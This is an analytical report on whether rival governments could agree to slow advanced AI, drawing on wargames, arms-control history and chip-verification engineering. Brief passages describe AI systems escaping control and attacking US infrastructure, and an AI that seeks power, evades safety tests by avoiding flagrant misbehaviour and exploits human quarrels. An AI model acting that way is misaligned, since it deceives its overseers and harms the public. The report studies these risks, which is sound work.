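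The AI Futures Project's game also has a player for the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in 30-minute rounds that each covered a few months. Adler rolled dice at the start and ended up playing a misaligned AI. Adler admits that a human player can't plan as well as a superintelligence would, so these games may make the AI too easy to beat.

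### Rare agreements and frequent cheating

The study of Intelligence Rising covers 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow the most advanced AI or develop it jointly. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating easier if the parties had put little work into verification. Usually at least one party cheated, and it had enough research capacity for the cheating to matter.

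Many other games ended in last-minute negotiations, most of which failed. Even when the teams hurriedly drafted an agreement, one of them often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting. The facilitators think the best chance of a good ending comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and then signing a treaty with strict verification.

In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to release the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, even though many players already knew about the dangers and had argued for safety earlier in the game. Some teams did pause at an earlier stage, which often prevented a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these pauses may be less realistic.

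Formal models predict such risk-taking near the end of a race, but the game format probably exaggerates it, because sessions have to end and players who risk catastrophe in the last ten minutes face no real consequences. A real executive would have more to lose, both by releasing a dangerous system and by waiting.

Cooperation also suffered because American companies often hid what they were doing from their government, though Chinese companies mostly worked with theirs. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. This is a concern for *AI 2040*, which depends on open research, although that plan also caps what companies may build. Secret cyber operations hindered cooperation too, and in many games a team lost its lead at the end because it had neglected security. Military build-ups were sometimes less destabilizing than cyber build-ups, perhaps because everyone could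 see them.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks to deter leaders, but in these games the leaders tried anyway. Fighting never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

American elections, which were decided by dice every two turns, also broke agreements. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually ended whatever trust had developed with other states. This result may reflect the players more than how real Republican presidents would behave. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways.

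The facilitators changed their minds and now think that when only one country's AI is going to dominate, a good outcome depends on a promise that democratic and non-democratic governments can both survive. Otherwise the country that is behind sees the leader's AI as a threat to its existence and has a reason to attack. They recognize that such a promise would be hard to enforce, since China could promise to let Western states build their own systems and then change its mind after getting there first. This is the commitment problem again, and the players had no better solution to it than the theorists. The facilitators suggest building safeguards into the AI systems themselves and letting the other side check them, which would require more openness about military secrets than states have ever accepted.

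### Crises in which American officials wanted China's help

RAND's players turned to Beijing more readily, in a scenario that gave them a strong reason to. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the game, starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computers worldwide.

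In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A government would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players in every run wanted faster ways to trace an attack.

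Once they knew the culprit was an AI, players in all four runs considered cooperation with China vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing for such emergencies, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 may partly meet this wish, though nothing suggests that the game influenced it. The players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos.

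Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one run consisted entirely of officials. A larger problem is that nobody played China, so the players never found out whether Beijing would answer, believe them or ask for something in return. The players also wanted help with an AI that had already escaped. They didn't have to agree beforehand to limit their own AI companies, which is much harder.

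Players were more divided when the crisis was a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already built AGI and asks the US government for support. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's.

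The players knew they could not tell whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and they wanted the government to be able to judge this quickly. Those who thought it would were readier to take steps that might destabilise relations with China, as the formal models would predict. If real governments behave the same way, evidence about the size of the advantage may affect the chances of an agreement as much as evidence about the danger does.

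The kind of disaster seems to matter too. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning. The fictional epidemic in CFG's scenarios leads to much the same response.

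*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals carried out cyberattacks using an AI model that the players' own government had funded. The ministers needed other countries' help because both the model and the attacks crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow to be useful during the crisis. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or with possible adversaries as well. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had through the first model's developer.

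Players in Intelligence Rising, the American exercises and the European ones all ran short of time and wished that somebody had prepared an agreement or a communication channel earlier. This is the best-supported finding about cooperation in these games because it recurred across quite different designs. However, any negotiation would look rushed in a two-hour game, and real diplomats might have months.

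Serving members of the US Congress have also played a war game about a crisis over Taiwan in which suspected Chinese hackers attacked American ports and railways (Defense One, 2026). The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving military forces would deter China or provoke it. They were practising defence, so the game offers little evidence about agreements to limit AI.

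### Who proposes the deal

The AI Futures Project has continued to run exercises since it published *AI 2027*. A player in two of them has published an account of both. In the first, the American president was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expects a real one to be. The president led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country, the other players acted as they thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

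China failed in the second game because it had little to offer. The US was ahead and expected to win the race, and neither its government nor its leading company worried enough about losing control of AI to slow down. China couldn't get partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the US. When the US proposed the deal in the first game, China's alternative was to lose the race, so almost any share of the future looked better.

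The comparison supports the order of events in *AI 2040*, where the leading country makes the offer. It also suggests that Chinese concern about AI would not be enough by itself to bring about a deal. But it covers only one game of each kind, and the second began only about nine months before superintelligence. One of the organisers thought China could have done better by pushing for a deal earlier and more boldly, and wanted to try again.

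The first game provides very little evidence about whether an American president would propose a pause, because the organisers assigned that attitude to the role. The project's games are also not independent evidence for its scenarios, since largely the same people designed both.

In the second game, the companies' safety tests also failed to detect that the AI was seeking power, because it kept to certain ethical limits and the tests mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour. A treaty might not fix this weakness. Every important person had AI advisers by then, and the AIs used each quarrel between humans to gain power. Negotiators in a real crisis might also depend on AI advice, which is another reason to reach an agreement early.

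### How far to trust the results

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report "few" agreements without giving a count. The facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and for the others they relied mainly on memory and, in some cases, a report to the client. This evidence is too thin to show how often players reached an agreement, let alone how often governments would.

The three facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the study, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Some of their findings follow partly from their rules. They built the game so that companies would outrun governments that did not act early, and then observed that companies usually did. Their conclusion that good outcomes almost always need coordination also follows partly from a rule. When several teams release the most advanced AI on the last turn, each rolls separately for safety, and the story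 ends badly if any roll fails. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, one release ends well 70% of the time, but two end well only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The conclusion therefore depends partly on the assumption that a single unsafe system would be disastrous.

The goals that players receive matter in a similar way. In Intelligence Rising, gaining military or cyber power counts towards winning, so it isn't surprising that teams pursue it. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes war games in which AI models had no specified goals and chose their moves freely. The results suggested that escalation in such games comes from the objectives and not from the models' dispositions. However, the study ran only three cases a few times each, and it can't show which of its changes mattered.

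The players are also unusual. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on dangers from AI, and most of the rest were for groups in Britain, the United States and continental Europe. Such players probably take the danger more seriously than the average minister, which may make them more willing to cooperate than real governments would be. If so, their failure to reach agreements is more worrying than it first appears.

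The results are least reliable on China. The facilitators saw teams playing China behave more steadily than teams playing the US and take safety at least as seriously. But most players came from the US and Europe and were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, so their behaviour shows how Western students and researchers imagine Beijing. The facilitators would like other teams to run such games in other parts of the world. This would help, especially if Chinese participants played their own government.

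Games can reveal gaps in a plan that someone drafting a treaty could easily miss, but they are less useful for estimating its chances of success. Teams in Intelligence Rising rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, even though hidden research repeatedly ruined their agreements. RAND's players found that they had no good way to shut down particular machines and might not be able to trust their own phones while negotiating with allies.

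The games are less useful for studying middle powers. The designers of Intelligence Rising tried adding other teams in early versions, but teams without advanced AI research, or the authority to regulate it, had few moves and hardly affected the result. Later games mostly left such teams out. Their weakness may reflect the real distribution of power, but the rules reward research capacity and give little credit for supplying inspectors or drafting a treaty that the superpowers might need later.

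## What the history of arms control and technology treaties suggests

Rival governments have negotiated limits on weapons for more than a century, and people on both sides of the argument about AI cite the results. Unlike games, treaties show what leaders accepted when they had something real to lose. But none of these treaties covered anything much like AI, so each is relevant only to the extent that its circumstances resemble those of AI.

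### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer came about and why it collapsed. Scientists had been warning of an arms race since 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to seek international control of atomic energy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. In March 1946 experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced a detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

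The report assumed that inspections alone would not work. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with a monopoly if the arrangement broke down. The hostage data centres in *AI 2040* are a more violent version of the same idea. Countries could run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the experts wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb.

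President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan, and Baruch rewrote it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode, the original relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto that punishment in the Security Council. The first step would be a survey of Soviet atomic resources, while the US would keep its bombs until the end of the process and could continue making more.

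Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. Baruch made the veto the main issue. The veto hardly mattered, since countries facing a serious violation could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. In December the commission backed the American plan ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. By then both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

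Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, "overdetermined". After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a bomb. He expected to catch up and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army and thought their monopoly would last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to attack the Soviet programme. Better diplomacy probably wouldn't have produced an agreement.

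The Soviet fear of attack was reasonable. Several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe think confidence in the American lead was one reason the US did not attack, along with war-weariness, poor intelligence and a shortage of bombs (it had 13 at the end of 1947). The same confidence made an agreement seem less urgent. If that pattern holds for AI, a government that sees its lead disappearing may become more interested in both a deal and sabotage.

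The episode casts some doubt on plans in which America secures a lead and then negotiates. The Soviet Union was behind in 1946, as China is in *AI 2040*, and responded by catching up. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military power among the changes that might have made a bargain possible. *AI 2040* offers better terms than Baruch did, because both countries admit inspectors in the first year and accept the same ceiling. But China would still have to reveal where its chips are, and America would still know the locations if the deal ended.

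This history also offers some encouragement. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, adopted a plan to give it up, even if many of its officials were insincere. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to fear of the bomb and a widespread feeling after World War II that ordinary politics had failed. Governments may have to decide about AI without having seen such a clear demonstration of the danger.

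### Agreements that governments did reach

The table compares five later cases.

| Agreement | What it limited | How members checked | How long it held | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five countries | International inspectors at civilian nuclear sites | In force since 1970 | Secret programmes and North Korea's withdrawal |
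| START I and New START | American and Soviet, later Russian, long-range nuclear forces | Satellites, data exchanges and short-notice inspections | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | The war in Ukraine and the lack of a successor |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's production of material usable in bombs | Close monitoring by international inspectors | About two years before the US left | A change of American president |
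| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | In force since 1975 | A large secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | In force since 1989 | Some illegal production |

START is the most detailed example of two rivals limiting themselves and checking each other. According to Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, compared with the 10,000 to 12,000 each had in 1991. New START cut the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the checks, which included 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, so inspectors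 learned the number but not the design.

New START mostly left the United States and Russia free to improve their weapons as long as they stayed within its numerical limits. An AI slowdown would have to do roughly the opposite, allowing more computers while limiting what the best systems can do. Small violations also mattered less under New START, because a country that can already destroy its rival gains little from another hundred warheads. By contrast, Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a military advantage.

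New START weakened in stages. The US and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia formally stopped inspections and data exchanges. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin would resume them only if the US ended its support for Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks. Russia still promised to keep to the treaty's main limits. Thomas Wright, a former American official, called what was left a "zombie extension", according to RFE/RL. Russia later offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification, but the US never replied and the treaty expired in February 2026.

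The US now wants a nuclear arms agreement that includes China. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) links China's reluctance partly to its smaller arsenal. On 19 November 2026, the US, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls this "useful but woefully insufficient". The five main nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no arms control, and no negotiations on a new treaty have begun. The US may also be losing the people it would need to conduct such negotiations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points to funding cuts at the State Department and at the offices that handle nonproliferation and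 intelligence.

*AI 2040* cites the end of START as one reason to prefer a slowdown to a halt, and Scott Alexander adds the Iran deal as a second warning in Astral Codex Ten. These warnings seem fair, but the two START treaties did not exactly collapse. Each lasted 15 years, and New START could not have run longer under its own terms. The deal in *AI 2040* needs to last 11 years. But New START's inspections lasted only nine years, and the *AI 2040* deal could not go several years without inspections.

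The Iran nuclear deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment and stockpile, and inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. President Trump still withdrew in 2018 because he considered the terms too weak, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. In June 2025 Israel and the US bombed its nuclear sites. Better verification would not have saved this agreement. Deals made by players of Intelligence Rising rarely survived a change of president, which may be more realistic than it looked.

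Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a different weakness, which was that they could miss undeclared work. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear sites they declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site they had been visiting. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. An AI agreement would have the same problem, since even perfect monitoring of known data centres would not reveal unknown ones.

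Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he sees the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case of a leading power restraining itself to get a deal. The restraint was slight, since the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and made a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, while the other members accepted inspections. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for the US and China stopping other countries from building dangerous AI than for the two limiting themselves.

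The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. It bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, largely because the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001, when the US rejected the draft, saying it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

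The Montreal Protocol worked much better. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. In 2018 scientists noticed from air measurements that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China without having to inspect every factory. Emissions fell soon after the authorities there acted. Air measurements can't reveal a secret AI training run, and a country that gives up more capable AI has no substitute that does the same job.

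### When inspectors would see too much

Some weapons are much easier to limit than others. In a chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain this by two features of the technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely armies and industries use it. If it is used everywhere, close inspections will also reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty.

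| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Satellites since the 1970s, drones and cyber weapons: almost no limits |

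A technology can become easier to limit by treaty when its military and civilian uses become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the US and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union launched its satellites and tested its missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so American negotiators asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets stood on large open launch pads. The US stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

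The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In talks in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. Later talks also failed, partly because inspectors would have seen equipment that American forces and companies used for many other purposes.

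Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the same category as these satellites, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control. The software that plans deliveries might also direct a swarm of drones, and inspectors would need to see algorithms and training data to tell the two uses apart. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Inspectors in a nuclear power station learn little about a country's conventional weapons or banks, but AI could end up running parts of both, so AI inspectors could learn about them too.

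This argument works best against a treaty that bans military AI and allows civilian AI. The slowdown in *AI 2040* would apply to both, so inspectors wouldn't need to tell them apart. They would need to know how many chips a data centre has and whether those chips are training a new model or running an old one. Counting chips is somewhat like counting missiles, because a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. It is harder to find out what the chips are doing without exposing customers' data, trade secrets or military work. Engineers would have to determine whether monitoring devices could reveal only the permitted information, and Vaynman and Volpe may be too quick to assume that they can't.

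Vaynman and Volpe's argument is stronger against limits on research. A better training method might be a few pages of code, written by people whose other work is legal. Here AI looks more like biology than missiles, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a state can hide among legitimate laboratories. *AI 2040* tries to avoid the problem by having companies publish their research, since inspectors can't steal what is already public. But governments would then have to start by giving up the secrets that Vaynman and Volpe expect them to protect.

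Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel", in which the leading countries and companies would agree to give military AI systems recognisable features, such as distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of markets. The cartel could keep ordinary arms control workable for AI-equipped weapons, but it wouldn't slow the development of AI, so it would do little about the dangers that most coordination scenarios address.

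### What makes AI harder to limit, and what might make it easier

In its early years, nuclear technology had almost no customers, and governments owned nearly all of it. Private companies develop AI, and a large part of the economy already uses it, so limits on AI would cost far more and face more opposition. AI also advances faster than countries can negotiate treaties. START I took nine years to negotiate and another three to come into force. An AI treaty that took half as long would probably cover systems that were no longer advanced.

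The narrow supply chain for chips is the best reason to think AI might be easier to limit. As Alexander points out, nearly all the designers and factories are in the US, China or places closely tied to one of them. American officials once had similar hopes for uranium. They secretly tried to corner the world's supply of high-grade ore, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction methods to use its own ore. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 surprised nearly all of them. Advanced chip factories are much harder to build than uranium mines, so relying on chips may not prove to be the same mistake, but it could over the life of a treaty meant to last a decade or more.

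AI may also endanger the country that builds it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a nuclear arsenal is extremely unlikely to go off by accident, but that he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on their makers under current conditions. A leader who believed this would have a selfish reason to keep the agreement. Roughly the same kind of self-interest made the Montreal Protocol easy to keep. But the danger restrains a government only if its leaders don't think they can manage it. Biological weapons also threaten the country that makes them, yet the Soviet Union continued its biological programme for years after the leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens.

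Kokotajlo still prefers the wartime US-Soviet alliance as a model for an AI agreement. Before joining it, the Soviet Union had been more or less an ally of Nazi Germany and had attacked Poland and Finland, and its spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project. The alliance shows that enemies can quickly start working together, even while spying on each other.

But the alliance required a different kind of cooperation than an AI agreement would. Each country would have fought Germany as hard as it could anyway, and neither had to hold back a weapon or prove that it wasn't building one. When America sent trucks, the Soviet Union could count them as they arrived. Under an AI agreement, each side would mostly promise not to do things, which is much harder to verify. The alliance also lasted only about four years and fell apart soon after the common enemy was defeated. Less than a year after the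 victory over Japan, the same two governments had to decide whether to accept limits on a new technology under the Baruch Plan.

### How the choice of cases shapes the lesson

People have drawn lessons from the Baruch Plan since at least the early 1970s, when a House Foreign Affairs Committee study, *The Baruch Plan*, offered the plan's failure as a guide for the coming SALT II negotiations on nuclear missiles. The US and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never approved it.

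Writers on AI have drawn quite different advice from the failure of the Baruch Plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty and that a treaty should make it easier for them to do so. It also cites the SALT treaties as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that agreements with dictatorships are hard, and that partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a single international monopoly. Both readings fit the facts, and we can't tell from one failure which of its many causes mattered most.

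Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole period as a single observation, which one large shock might have changed, and recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions instead of relying on the outcome. They also had much better sources on the American side than on the Soviet side, so their evidence is stronger on how officials in a democracy talk themselves out of an offer than on what might have persuaded Stalin.

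Successful treaties can also be misleading evidence. Governments mostly sign agreements they expect to be able to keep and verify, so existing treaties come disproportionately from the easier cases. START's long life is some evidence that governments can limit missiles in silos, but weaker evidence that they can limit a technology they have not yet found a way to inspect.

Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem by surveying 24 military technologies instead of picking a few famous ones, but only five fall in the dead zone at any point, and one is motor vehicles. The survey also leaves out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, partly because governments had little to gain from limiting them. AI is largely a technology of this kind, as Vaynman and Volpe stress, so their conclusion about it goes beyond the cases they studied. No government has yet tried to limit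 microprocessors out of fear that they might escape its control, so the lack of treaties about them can't show how such an attempt would go.

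## Whether compliance could be checked: engineering studies of verification

Past treaties do not settle whether inspectors could check AI data centres without learning a rival's secrets. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have treated this as an engineering problem, asking what would have to be built, how long it would take, and whether a determined government could get around it.

Most coordination scenarios depend on whether compliance could be checked, because outsiders can't see what software a country is running. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, that new ways of verifying missiles eventually helped the US and the Soviet Union conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025),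 write that governments without verification fall back on less precise measures. American export controls on AI chips, for instance, affect harmless buyers as well as military ones.

### Why inspectors would count chips

Compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy in secret. Specialised chips handle AI work far better than ordinary ones, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could also track the rare machines those factories need, which would probably prevent secret chip production for years.

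The largest sites are also hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading site in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. If the trends continued, the leading site in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, treats satellite pictures as an independent check on the construction and operation of such sites.

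Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than searching for data centres, because a cheating government would avoid building a conspicuous one. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which contain AI chips. A search might find a site with more than 50,000 AI chips but could easily miss smaller ones, and developers are learning to train a single model across several sites.

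Counting only specialised chips would also miss the most powerful consumer graphics chips, which are nearly as capable. Harack and colleagues point out that a treaty might have to cover those too, or require manufacturers to limit the AI work those chips can do.

### From the factory to a registered site

The first step is a registry in which owners declare every AI chip and its location, and report any sale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in less than a year. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres and check that a random sample of the chips is there. Cameras and guards would keep anyone from removing chips between visits. Gathering the chips in a few large facilities would make them easier to monitor, and companies could still own and use them.

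New chips are easier to track because inspectors can follow them from the factory. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of their locations when they wrote in November 2024. Finding them would depend on sales records, intelligence and informants.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how hard that could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so outsiders can discover a lot. But the uncertainty in the estimate is larger than the whole covert project described in *AI 2040*. An agreement would help, because China would have to declare all its chips, however it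 got them, and inspectors would count the smuggled chips in ordinary Chinese data centres along with the rest.

Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers at known places. The delay would show roughly how far away a chip was. Each chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device impersonate the chip. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a major state. They expect better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop and more than another year to replace a large share of existing chips. Enclosing existing chips in tamper-resistant cases with a small secure processor would be faster. They estimate that this would take one to two years for development and a year for manufacturing and fitting.

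Governments would also have to set a size below which data centres need not be declared. Several sites with 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. Harack and colleagues assume that small sites matter, which makes their conclusions more robust but means inspecting many more sites.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

A camera can show that a chip is in its rack but not whether it is being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties agree on the code a chip will run and see the result without seeing each other's data. But a government would have to trust the chip, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 draft from MIRI, thinks rival states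 will not overcome this problem soon. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

Devices outside the chip therefore look more promising in most of the studies. These include power meters, other sensors, and network taps that copy the data passing through a cable. Such devices don't need the newest manufacturing methods, so the parties could make them together or test them thoroughly.

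Scher and Thiergart particularly like the crude method of limiting how fast data can travel between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers to users, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups exchange when training a model together. This method needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would never see any code. It would suit the first-year ban on training in *AI 2040*. The kits still have to be built and tested, as Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged to Rodriguez and Cox.

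### Re-running a sample of the work

A longer agreement that allows some training would need more detailed evidence. Cankaya's design relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. A hash reveals nothing about the content, but it changes if anyone alters the data. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. A glass splitter gives the inspecting country's device a copy of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. The device computes hashes and sends out only those.
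2. The owner computes the same hashes to confirm that the device is sending nothing else. It keeps the original data on site, with a list of what each part contains.
3. Later, the inspecting country chooses some hashes at random, and the owner has to put the data behind them into a sealed room inside the data centre.
4. Computers belonging to the owner, the inspecting country and a third party check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare the results. They also check whether the rules allowed the work.
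5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. A missing record counts as a failure by the owner, and a result that doesn't match leads to an investigation.

Each country has to trust only its own computers. The shared parts are optical components simple enough for both countries to inspect under a microscope. Harack and colleagues propose a similar check, but would run it in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya prefers to keep even encrypted secrets on the owner's premises, although this means guarding many more rooms.

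Sampling keeps inspection manageable because the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction p of the recorded work breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − p)^n. After 300 clean checks, inspectors can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1% of the work, and after 3,000, less than about 0.1%.

But a limit on the share of violations becomes less reassuring as compute grows. In *AI 2040*, 60 billion H100-equivalents exist by 2034, so 0.1% of them is 60 million. Inspectors would need about 360,000 checks without finding a violation to rule out misuse of 500,000 H100-equivalents. That may still be practical, since Cankaya expects computers to screen millions of tasks a day.

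Sampling also tests only the work that appears in the records. To show that the chips had no time left for other work, inspectors must compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done. They must also guard and shield the building to stop data from bypassing the taps.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different result. Cankaya has shown that software can reproduce the rounding for a small model with 4 billion parameters if the owner records a few details. Training is harder to check than the use of a trained model, because the chips exchange far more data during training and the taps would have to keep up.

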